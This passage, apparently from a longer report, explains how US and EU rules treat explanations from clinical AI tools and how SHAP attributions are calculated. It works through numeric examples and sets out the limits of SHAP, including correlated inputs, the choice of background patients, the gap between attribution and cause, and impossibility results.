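| Full reports of the studies | Identified, with a summary of each study's strength | Not available to the clinician |
| Studies that best match this patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings and contraindications | Shown | Not shown |

The clinician therefore has to be able to read the cited sources and see why they apply to this patient. For the patient with pneumonia, a penicillin allergy and failing kidneys, a list of general articles on pneumonia would not be enough. The tool would do better to cite studies or guidelines that cover the allergy and the kidney failure, and to report if it found none. It could even recommend a single antibiotic, because the FDA lists a tool that does this among those it doesn't intend to regulate. That leniency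 doesn't apply if the tool relies on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources, such as peer-reviewed literature or clinical guidelines.

It is harder to say whether a language model could meet the whole independent-review criterion. Neither of the FDA's examples involves one, and Covington lists AI among the subjects the revised guidance doesn't address. The guidance mentions AI only as one possible method behind a recommendation. A company can describe how its tool searches for papers more easily than it can describe the vast amount of text its model learned from. The chemotherapy tool also takes its ranking directly from the outcomes in the studies, whereas a language model writes its own sentences, so a clinician who can open every source still has to check that the sources support what the model wrote.

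### Labels for predictive tools in health records

Another American rule, HTI-1, covers electronic health record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users a set of facts about the tool. ONC calls these facts source attributes, and people in the industry often call the whole set a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post critical of the rule's repeal, counts 31 source attributes.

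The attributes cover who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how its developer validated it and how well it performs. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users also had to be able to find out which uses were out of scope, and all of this information had to be in plain language. The attributes don't explain any single patient's score, so a hospital could have all this information and still not know why an alarm went off for a particular patient.

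In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, it proposed to abolish the requirement for these attributes. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement unchanged. ONC went ahead anyway and published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026.

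National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC dropped only 14 of the 34 certification criteria it had wanted to drop. However, it removed the source attributes requirement and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, both of which end on 28 December 2026. Developers may still publish the source information, and hospitals may still demand it in their contracts.

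ONC's main reason was developers' reports that most clinicians never engaged with the labels. It also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is covered by the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the labels at the bedside but replies that the main readers were a hospital's purchasing and safety teams, who could use a label to decide whether to buy a tool and later to compare its performance with the supplier's promises. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports a similar objection from hospitals and clinicians, who said the work of vetting AI would now fall on them. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

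Nonalgorithmic's reply is convincing, because a label that a committee reads once before a purchase can protect thousands of patients whose doctors never see it. The FDA's guidance on independent review will preserve some of the same information, since it also covers inputs, data and validation. But a developer who concludes that its software is exempt doesn't have to submit it to the FDA for review, so the hospital may be the only one to check whether clinicians can review the basis for the software's recommendations.

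### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places the heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, and AI for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Software that provides good explanations is not exempt. Three of the Act's articles deal with explanation, each for a different person.

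Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and any features it has for explaining its output.

Article 14 aims to protect patients through the judgement of the person who oversees the system, such as a radiologist. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. These duties still apply when decisions are urgent. A sepsis alarm might fail the American test because nobody has time to review it, but as a high-risk system in Europe it would still have to come with what a clinician needs to interpret it.

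Article 86 lets a patient ask a hospital for an explanation if the hospital bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects the patient in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A SHAP chart alone would probably not be enough, because it describes the model's score but not how the doctor interpreted it.

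This right covers only systems on the Annex III list. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, but it doesn't include medical devices as such. If an X-ray tool missed a patient's pneumonia, the patient would therefore usually have no claim under Article 86, although the hospital and the radiologist would benefit from Articles 13 and 14.

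None of this is fully in effect yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which is now in force. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the high-risk duties will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

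These dates apply to the Act's chapter containing Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so patients will probably get little use from it before December 2027.

Besides a delay, MedTech Europe (2026), the device manufacturers' association, wanted the EU to apply the AI requirements through the existing medical device regulations alone. Negotiators exempted industrial AI but not medical devices, so device manufacturers will have to comply with both sets of rules. The EU did make some concessions. The bodies that already assess medical devices will check the AI requirements in the same procedure, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Taylor Wessing adds that the European Commission will be able to limit particular AI Act requirements where the device rules already impose equivalent ones.

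### No method by name

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the three European articles name SHAP, Grad-CAM or any other explanation method, and the American source attributes didn't call for one either. The FDA wants clinicians to understand the basis of a recommendation, and Article 14 refers only to the available interpretation tools and methods. Developers can therefore use a readable model, a graph like the one in the Norwegian study, or a method that doesn't exist yet.

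The FDA's recommendations on independent review contain no measure of faithfulness, so a developer could show clinicians a plausible but unfaithful list of key variables. The framework by the agency's researchers does include faithfulness, but the FDA doesn't tell developers in its guidance to use that framework. In Europe, technical standards could eventually cover such details. Taylor Wessing notes that one reason for the postponement is that the standards and guidance that developers need to comply with the Act aren't ready.

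## How SHAP divides a risk score among a patient's data

Regulators do not require a particular explanation method, and developers of risk scores most often choose SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It is one of several feature attribution methods, which assign a number to each input's effect. SHAP takes the difference between a patient's score and the average score of a reference group, called the background patients, and divides it among the patient's inputs.

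The gap is hard to divide because, in most machine learning models, an input doesn't always add the same amount. A raised creatinine, which suggests that the kidneys are failing, might barely change the score of an otherwise healthy patient but add a lot when lactate is also high. How much creatinine adds therefore depends on which other inputs the model already has. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the amount each one adds.

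### A worked example

Suppose a model uses lactate, age and creatinine to predict a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Each value can be known or unknown, so there are eight combinations, each with its own prediction.

| Known inputs | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Lactate | 20% |
| Age | 14% |
| Creatinine | 12% |
| Lactate and age | 26% |
| Lactate and creatinine | 30% |
| Age and creatinine | 16% |
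| All three | 39% |

The patient's score is 39% and the average is 10%, so the three inputs have to account for 29 percentage points. If the software adds lactate first, then age, then creatinine, the prediction climbs from 10 to 20, then 26, then 39. Lactate gets 10 points, age 6 and creatinine 13. In the reverse order, creatinine gets only 2 points, age 4 and lactate 23. There is no medical reason to prefer either order, so SHAP uses all six possible orders.

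| Order | Lactate | Age | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, age, creatinine | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Lactate, creatinine, age | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Age, lactate, creatinine | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Age, creatinine, lactate | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| Creatinine, lactate, age | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| Creatinine, age, lactate | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 16 | 6 | 7 |

The SHAP values are 16 for lactate, 6 for age and 7 for creatinine, and they add up to 29.

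### The Shapley formula

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published this averaging rule in 1953, in *A Value for n-Person Games*, to work out what a game is worth to each player when the players can cooperate. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* mentions later uses in economics and in measuring power. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned the rule into SHAP, which treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings. They also showed that six existing methods for explaining predictions had the same form, a starting value plus one number per input.

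For an input i, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ (phi) is the SHAP value of input i.
- M is the total number of inputs, which is three in the example.
- S is a set of known inputs that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in it.
- Σ means adding up the results for every possible S, including the empty set.
- v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known, and v(S ∪ {i}) is the prediction once i joins them. The difference is what i adds.
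- The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. By convention, 0! is 1.

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Lactate comes first in two of the six orders, so its effect on the empty set has a weight of 1/3. It comes after age alone in one order and after creatinine alone in one order, which gives weights of 1/6 each, and it comes last in two. The calculation for lactate is therefore:

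1/3 × (20 − 10) + 1/6 × (26 − 14) + 1/6 × (30 − 12) + 1/3 × (39 − 16) = 16

### Why no other division will do

One could divide the 29 points in many other ways, for instance by giving each input a third. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets all four of these conditions:

- The values add up to the gap between the patient's score and the average score (efficiency).
- Two inputs that always add the same amount, whatever else is known, get the same value (symmetry).
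- An input that never changes the prediction gets zero.
- If a model's output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, each input's value is the sum of its values in the two smaller models (additivity).

Splitting the 29 points by the inputs needed to produce them helps show why these conditions allow only one way to divide the score. On their own, lactate adds 10 points, age adds 4 and creatinine adds 2. Lactate and creatinine together add 20, which is 8 more than the sum of their separate effects. Lactate and age together add 2 points beyond their separate effects, age and creatinine add none, and the last 3 points appear only when all three inputs are known.

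Additivity lets us divide each of these portions separately. An input that has no part in a portion gets nothing from it, and inputs that are equally necessary to it must share it equally. Lactate therefore gets its own 10 points, half of the 8 it shares with creatinine, half of the 2 it shares with age, and a third of the 3 that all three share, which makes 16. Creatinine gets 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, and age gets 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

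So only 2 of creatinine's 7 points come from creatinine alone. The other 5 are its share of effects that also depend on lactate or age, but a chart with one bar per input can't show this. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues therefore developed SHAP interaction values in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which separate an input's own effect from its joint effect with each other input. For example, in a model of worsening kidney disease, a high white-cell count changed the predicted risk more when blood urea was also high.

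Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions. Theirs includes consistency, which means that if a model changes so that an input matters more, that input's value must not fall. An older method for decision trees fails this condition because it uses only the order in which the tree tests the inputs. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found that this method gave too little credit to inputs tested near the top of a tree, which are often the most important.

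These conditions guarantee a consistent way to divide the 29 points once the eight predictions are known, but they don't specify how to obtain the seven predictions in which some of the patient's data is missing.

### Filling in a missing input

Most models can't run when an input such as age is missing. SHAP keeps the original model and simulates a missing input by replacing its value with values from the background patients. An older method instead trained a separate model for every combination of inputs, which requires eight models for three inputs and over a thousand for ten.

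To find the prediction when only lactate is known, the software combines this patient's lactate with the age and creatinine of the first background patient. It runs the model on this mixture and gets, say, 12%. It repeats this for each of the other background patients and averages the results. If there are three others and their results are 15%, 21% and 32%, the average of all four is 20%, which is the figure in the table. When no inputs are known, the software copies every value from the background patients, so the result is their average score.

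In symbols, with f for the model, x for this patient and z for a background patient:

v(S) = average over all z of f(inputs in S from x, all other inputs from z)

Lundberg and Lee define the prediction with missing inputs as the model's expected prediction given the known values. Copying missing values from background patients gives the same result only if the inputs are independent of each other, which medical measurements rarely are. The result also depends on who the background patients are.

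### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, so M inputs have 2^M combinations. Three inputs have eight. The Sepsis ImmunoScore uses up to 22 inputs, which would have 4,194,304 combinations. With 100 background patients, the software would have to run the model about 419 million times to explain one score. Two methods avoid running the model this many times.

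KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, tries only a sample of the combinations. It then looks for the simple sum that best matches the model's predictions for them:

prediction ≈ starting value + the φ of every known input

This is a weighted linear regression. The weight of a combination with s known inputs is:

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

C(M, s) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite when none or all of the inputs are known, which forces the sum to start at the average score and end at the patient's score. Among the other combinations, those with only one input known or only one missing get the most weight, because they show most clearly what a single input does. With all the combinations included, the regression gives exactly the Shapley values, which in the example are again 16, 6 and 7.

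KernelSHAP works with any model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. But it estimates its values from a sample of input combinations, and a different sample gives slightly different values, so a clinician who opened the same patient's chart twice could see bars of different lengths. More sampling reduces this noise but takes time. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease model with little noise. That model had 333 inputs, and the data covered 10,745 clinic visits.

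TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, but it works only for models built from decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) set out the algorithm, and *Explainable AI for Trees* later made it the core of a set of tools called TreeExplainer. When an input is missing, the main version of TreeSHAP follows both branches of any split on that input and weights each by the share of training patients who went that way, so it doesn't need to copy values from background patients. Suppose a tree splits on whether lactate is above 2, and lactate is unknown. If 80% of the training patients went to a branch that predicts 5% and the rest to one that predicts 25%, the result is 9%.

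Even in a model with hundreds of inputs, each path down a tree tests only a few of them. TreeSHAP can therefore go down each tree once, tracking the proportion of all input combinations, grouped by size, that would reach each end point, instead of checking every combination separately. Because of additivity, it can then sum the values from the separate trees.

The work grows in proportion to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of end points in any tree and D is the depth of the deepest tree. The kidney-disease model had 2,300 trees, each at most five questions deep, so no tree had more than 32 end points. That comes to about 1.8 million units of work per patient, whereas the number of combinations of 333 inputs has 101 digits.

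TreeSHAP's values are exact only in that it applies the formula without approximation. The algorithm's other version, which uses background patients, is also exact but can give different values for the same patient because it fills in missing inputs differently.

### Log-odds and percentages

The example used percentages, but many SHAP charts use log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a risk of 10% means odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −2.20 in this case. A 50% risk has log-odds of zero, and lower risks have negative log-odds.

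The main reason for this scale is that a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while log-odds can take any value. If a patient's risk is already 95%, another risk factor can't add 10 percentage points, but it can always add to the log-odds. Many tree-based models therefore add up their trees' outputs in log-odds and convert only the total to a probability. According to the *waterfall plot* page of SHAP's documentation, SHAP by default explains the output of classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular program for building tree-based models, before that conversion.

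If the eight predictions in the example are first converted to log-odds, the same formula gives new SHAP values.

| | Percentage points | Log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 16 | 0.99 | 2.70 |
| Age | 6 | 0.37 | 1.45 |
| Creatinine | 7 | 0.38 | 1.47 |
| All three (before rounding) | 29 | 1.75 | 5.75 |

A chart in log-odds would start at −2.20 and end at −0.45. A doctor who expects percentages may wonder how a high-risk patient can have a negative score, or may read lactate's 0.99 as 99% or as one percentage point. Model builders have been confused too. In February 2018, the user asstergi asked on the project's GitHub page why a chart's starting and final values were both outside the range from 0 to 1, and the answer was that they were log-odds.

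Even when clinicians know the unit, the same bar can stand for very different changes in risk. A bar of 0.99 in log-odds raises a risk of 1% to less than 3%, but a risk of 50% to 73%. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues point out that there is no simple way to convert the bars to percentage points one by one. The software has to recalculate the values in percentage points, and the order of the bars can change. If the prediction from age alone had been 14.5% instead of 14%, creatinine would still have had a longer bar than age in percentage points, but a shorter one in log-odds.

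Percentage points are better for a clinical screen if the software can calculate them, because the score is a percentage. A developer who keeps log-odds should at least label the axis and print the patient's risk as a percentage next to it.

### An early system for the operating room

Prescience, one of the first clinical systems built on these ideas, avoids the problem in a different way. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues described it in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017) and published it in a journal the following year. It predicts whether a patient will develop hypoxaemia (a shortage of oxygen in the blood), defined as a blood oxygen saturation of 92% or lower, in the next five minutes of an operation. They trained it on records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals.

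Adding log-odds has the same effect as multiplying odds, so Prescience displays each SHAP value as a multiplier. In the researchers' illustration, a normal pulse multiplies the patient's odds of hypoxaemia by 0.75, a low tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath) by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and all other factors by 1.2. Together they make the odds 2.4 times the typical level. Most people find "2.4 times" easier to understand than a log-odds value of 0.88, but it can mislead them if they mistake odds for risk. Multiplying the odds by 2.4 raises a 1% risk to about 2.4%, but raises a 50% risk to only 71%.

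Prescience used 3,905 inputs during surgery, far too many to show in a chart. Many were versions of the same measurement, such as the average oxygen saturation over the past few seconds and over the past few minutes. The researchers treated each group of versions as a single input, so an anaesthesiologist would see one bar for oxygen saturation. They also replaced the full set of background patients with 20 typical cases, which let them calculate an explanation in less than five seconds.

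In one recorded operation, the predicted risk suddenly rose, and the chart attributed most of the increase to a drop in tidal volume. The patient later developed hypoxaemia. Such a display is attractive because an anaesthesiologist can act on tidal volume, unlike body mass index. But the model had learned from operations in which anaesthesiologists were already intervening, so a low predicted risk meant a low risk under usual care. A patient with a low score might still need treatment.

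To check the explanations, the researchers replaced one measurement at a time with values from other patients and recorded how much the model's output changed. These changes matched the SHAP values closely for carbon dioxide in exhaled breath (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match). The match was somewhat weaker for the oxygen concentration in the gas the patient inhaled (R² = 0.81). These results suggest that the SHAP values were calculated correctly, but they are weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because SHAP also works by substituting values from other patients.

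Five anaesthesiologists who reviewed recorded operations predicted hypoxaemia better with Prescience than without it, but the comparison doesn't show how much the explanations helped beyond the risk score itself. According to the University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018), the team planned to refine the system further before hospitals could use it. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) report that SHAP has become the dominant explanation method in anaesthesiology, but that prediction models remain largely unused at the bedside.

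### Waterfalls, bar charts and written summaries

A waterfall plot is one way to display SHAP values. It starts at the bottom with the average prediction, and each row moves the total up (in red) or down (in blue) until it reaches the patient's score. SHAP puts the largest values at the top. In the example, the plot would start at 10%, rise to 16% with age and 23% with creatinine, and reach 39% with lactate.

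A waterfall plot clearly shows that the values add up, but its running totals are easy to misread. The 16% after the first step looks like the risk given the patient's age, which is actually 14%. The 23% after the second step looks like the risk given age and creatinine, which is 16%. By default, the plot also has at most ten rows, so for a model with 22 inputs, nine rows would show one input each and the tenth would combine the other 13. Thirteen small effects in the same direction can add up to a large one that the clinician can't inspect.

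In a bar chart, every bar starts from the same zero line, so the inputs are easier to compare. The chart might not show the average risk or the patient's score, though. Bars of 16, 7 and 6 points look the same whether they raise the risk from an average of 10% to 39% or from an average of 40% to 69%, so the screen should also display both figures. In a global explanation, each bar shows the average size of an input's effect across many patients. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues warn that such averages hide rare but large effects, and they prefer a plot with one dot per patient. In their model of deaths in the general population, some blood tests had little effect overall but were extremely important for a few people.

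A written summary might tell the doctor that the patient's predicted risk is 39%, compared with an average of 10%, and that lactate accounts for 16 of the extra 29 points. Software can produce this sentence from a template, but some developers now use a language model, which can also explain what lactate is. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) built a tool that sends SHAP values and plots to ChatGPT. During development, ChatGPT sometimes confused two labels on a waterfall plot, E[f(X)] for the average prediction and f(x) for this patient's prediction. In the example above, that mistake could make the summary report a risk of 10% instead of 39%. They added definitions of both symbols to the instructions. They used GPT-4o, and newer models may make this mistake less often, but a template avoids it entirely.

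*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that reads transcripts of psychiatric interviews and predicts whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. Standard SHAP charts for text give each word a value, which fits poorly with how psychiatrists think about symptoms. With clinicians' help, the researchers combined the values by symptom, such as suspiciousness or ideas of guilt. They also produced short texts about the symptoms that had most influenced the prediction. They then asked 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants to rate seven explanation formats from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

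| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with influential words highlighted | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One written summary | 4.08 |
| Several written summaries | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with one written summary | 4.32 |

The combination of chart and text came first, but the differences between the top four formats were not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that these clinicians preferred sentences to charts of single words, but it does not show which kind of text is best. Ratings of how well each format matched clinical reasoning and intuition followed a similar pattern, but only five people gave them. The questionnaire introduced CHiRPE as "very exciting" and more than 90% accurate, which may have made the respondents more generous.

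The ratings measure how interpretable the formats seemed, but nobody tested whether the clinicians had understood the model correctly. This gives written summaries an unfair advantage. The study's example reads like an ordinary clinical note because it describes a person's recurring guilt and quotes their words, but it contains no SHAP values and describes the patient more than the model. A small language model wrote these summaries, and an automated check flagged 6.76% of their statements as contradictions.

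## What a SHAP value does not tell a clinician

A clinician can draw the wrong conclusion from the chart even when the software has calculated every SHAP value correctly. For the patient with a 39% risk of dying, lactate's SHAP value of 16 doesn't mean that lactate is harming the patient, or that treating it would lower the risk by 16 points.

### Two readings of the same lactate

Suppose each patient's record contains a laboratory lactate and a bedside lactate, and the two always agree. The model uses the laboratory reading and ignores the bedside one. Its average score is 10%, and one patient's high lactate raises the score to 30%, so SHAP divides 20 points between the two readings. The split depends on how the software fills in a reading when it treats that reading as missing.

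| | Filled in independently | Filled in from patients with matching values |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with neither reading known | 10% | 10% |
| Prediction with laboratory reading known | 30% | 30% |
| Prediction with bedside reading known | 10% | 30% |
| Prediction with both known | 30% | 30% |
| SHAP value of laboratory reading | 20 | 10 |
| SHAP value of bedside reading | 0 | 10 |

The methods differ only when the bedside reading alone is known. Independent filling takes the laboratory reading from any background patient, so the prediction stays at the average. Matched filling takes it only from patients with the same bedside reading. Their laboratory readings are just as high, so the prediction is 30%.

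The values 20 and 0 describe the model's calculation, because deleting the bedside reading would not change any score. Either reading would be enough to work out the score, so the values 10 and 10 describe the information in the readings. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". SHAP's standard software would normally give 20 and 0.

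Independent filling runs the model on patients who couldn't exist, such as one with a laboratory lactate of 8 and a bedside lactate of 1. That is harmless here, but a model that uses both readings may behave strangely on combinations absent from its training data. Matched filling can give a long bar to an input the model doesn't use. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers that demonstrate this. A hospital checking whether a model uses patients' insurance status could therefore wrongly conclude that it does.

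Correlated inputs can also hide an important factor. If a model draws equally on four versions of lactate, the chart might show four bars of 5 points each, all shorter than a 6-point bar for age, although lactate contributes 20 points in total. Prescience avoided this by grouping related measurements into one bar.

A bedside lactate reading can have a SHAP value of zero and still be informative. A retrained model might use it instead of the laboratory reading and make the same predictions, with the two SHAP values swapped. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant" that readers can confuse when they see a zero. The bedside reading is irrelevant to this model's calculation, but it is still associated with death. Each reading adds nothing once the other is known. Whether changing lactate would change the patient's outcome is a separate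 question. Raskutti and colleagues argue that no single definition is correct for every purpose, so users have to know which one their method measures.

### The comparison group

The length of the bars also depends on the background patients. A 39% risk leaves 29 points to explain if the background patients come from an ordinary ward with an average risk of 10%. It leaves only 4 if they come from an intensive-care unit with an average of 35%. The two charts might look like this:

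| | Ward patients as background | Intensive-care patients as background |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 10% | 35% |
| Lactate | +16 | +1 |
| Age | +6 | +5 |
| Creatinine | +7 | −2 |
| This patient's risk | 39% | 39% |

The patient and the model are the same in both columns. The SHAP value for creatinine changes sign because this patient's kidneys, though failing, work better than the typical intensive-care patient's. A doctor would be wrong to read the negative value as a sign of healthy kidneys.

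Both charts are correct. The ward chart suits a doctor deciding whether to move the patient to intensive care, and the intensive-care chart suits one deciding whom to see first on the unit. Problems arise when the screen doesn't show which comparison group was used, or when the supplier's comparison group comes from other hospitals and is unlike the doctor's own patients.

Some developers replace the background patients with one artificial reference, such as a patient with every input set to zero. Nobody has an age, blood pressure and lactate of zero, so it is unclear what such a chart compares the patient with. Bilodeau and colleagues tested two artificial references with Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, and found that the choice affected how well the method worked. They saw no way to know in advance which reference would suit a given task.

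### Attribution is not cause

A drug that cleared lactate from the blood without restoring oxygen to the tissues would shorten the lactate bar and lower the predicted risk, but the patient would be just as ill.

The same confusion is more dangerous when an input records what clinicians have done. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, developed a sepsis model that many American hospitals adopted. A company director told Healthcare IT News (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*) that the model's 50 variables included medication orders. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the developers also defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model was therefore learning to predict something clinicians had already noticed.

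Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, this order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then left out the predictions made after each of these two points.

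| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to chance. The model did no better than chance before clinicians had acted. Earlier predictions also draw on less data, which may explain part of the fall in AUROC.

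Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the inputs encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and reported benefits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The Michigan figures describe an older version of the model. Epic has released a newer one that uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to the same publication's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

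Suppose an order for antibiotics raises a patient's score from 5% to 20% in a model like this one. A SHAP chart with a 15-point bar for antibiotics would accurately show the order's effect on the model's score. But a doctor who read the bar as a cause would conclude that the antibiotics were endangering the patient. Cancelling them would bring the score back down to 5% and leave the infection untreated. A more likely mistake is to treat the bar as confirmation of an infection, when it reflects only the doctor's own suspicion that led to the order.

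### What happens if the input changes

A long positive bar for lactate does not necessarily mean that the model's score would rise if lactate rose. This is an easy mistake even for a clinician who wants to know only about the model, not about the patient's body. Suppose three models use lactate alone, every background patient has a lactate of 2, and this patient has a lactate of 4.

| | Risk at 2 | Risk at 3 | Risk at 4 (this patient) | Risk at 5 | SHAP value |
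|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | +20 |
| Model B | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | +20 |
| Model C | 10% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0 |

Lactate has the same SHAP value in models A and B, but a further rise in lactate would increase the score in model A and reduce it in model B. In model C, its SHAP value is zero, but the score would change if lactate rose or fell.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete, which is another name for Shapley's efficiency condition, and linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate functions of single inputs, each input's value depends only on its own function. SHAP is both. The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attribution and uses it to decide which of two ways the model responds to a small change in an input. For that person:

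specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the test correctly detects one kind of behaviour 60% of the time, it can detect the other at most 40% of the time, so overall it does no better than random guessing.

This is a worst-case result, because a test has to work for every model of the type in question. It applies only to types of model flexible enough to behave like models B and C, such as neural networks. It doesn't apply to linear models, which respond to an input in the same way everywhere. The theorem shows that SHAP values can't be relied on to predict how the score will respond to a change, but not that they are wrong as a division of the gap between the score and the average.

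Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether SHAP is as uninformative for ordinary models as the theorem allows. They trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of them clinical, then used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. The networks were small, and the tests didn't include the tree-based models behind many clinical risk scores.

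If a doctor wants to know how the score would respond to a lactate of 5, the software can change the input and run the model again in a fraction of a second. Checking many inputs thoroughly takes longer. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten pixels of a watermark on an image, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that are sensitive to it, with no false alarms. Rerunning the model still doesn't show cause and effect in the patient, because it changes only a number in the record.

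### Credit for an irrelevant input

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang go further and argue that SHAP can give the most credit to an input with no bearing on the prediction. A small example from *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) can easily be put in clinical terms. A model predicts risk from two yes-or-no facts about a patient. The four possible combinations are equally common, and the average predicted risk is 26%.

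| | No fever | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Not on a ventilator | 6% | 38% |
| On a ventilator | 30% | 30% |

For example, a patient might be on a ventilator and have a fever. If the software adds the ventilator first, the prediction rises from 26% to 30%, and fever then adds nothing. If it adds fever first, the prediction rises from 26% to 34%, and the ventilator then lowers it to 30%. The ventilator's two contributions, +4 and −4 points, average zero, while fever's, 0 and +8, average 4. The chart would suggest that this patient's score is due to fever, even though a patient on a ventilator scores 30% with or without a fever.

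*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) measures how often SHAP ranks an irrelevant input above a relevant one. It covers all 65,534 models with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, excluding the two that always give the same answer. An input counts as irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to none of the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee that prediction. SHAP misranked inputs in this way for at least one combination of inputs in 61.7% of the models, and for about 10% of all predictions. In 1.9% of the models, an irrelevant input received the largest value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of yes-or-no inputs.

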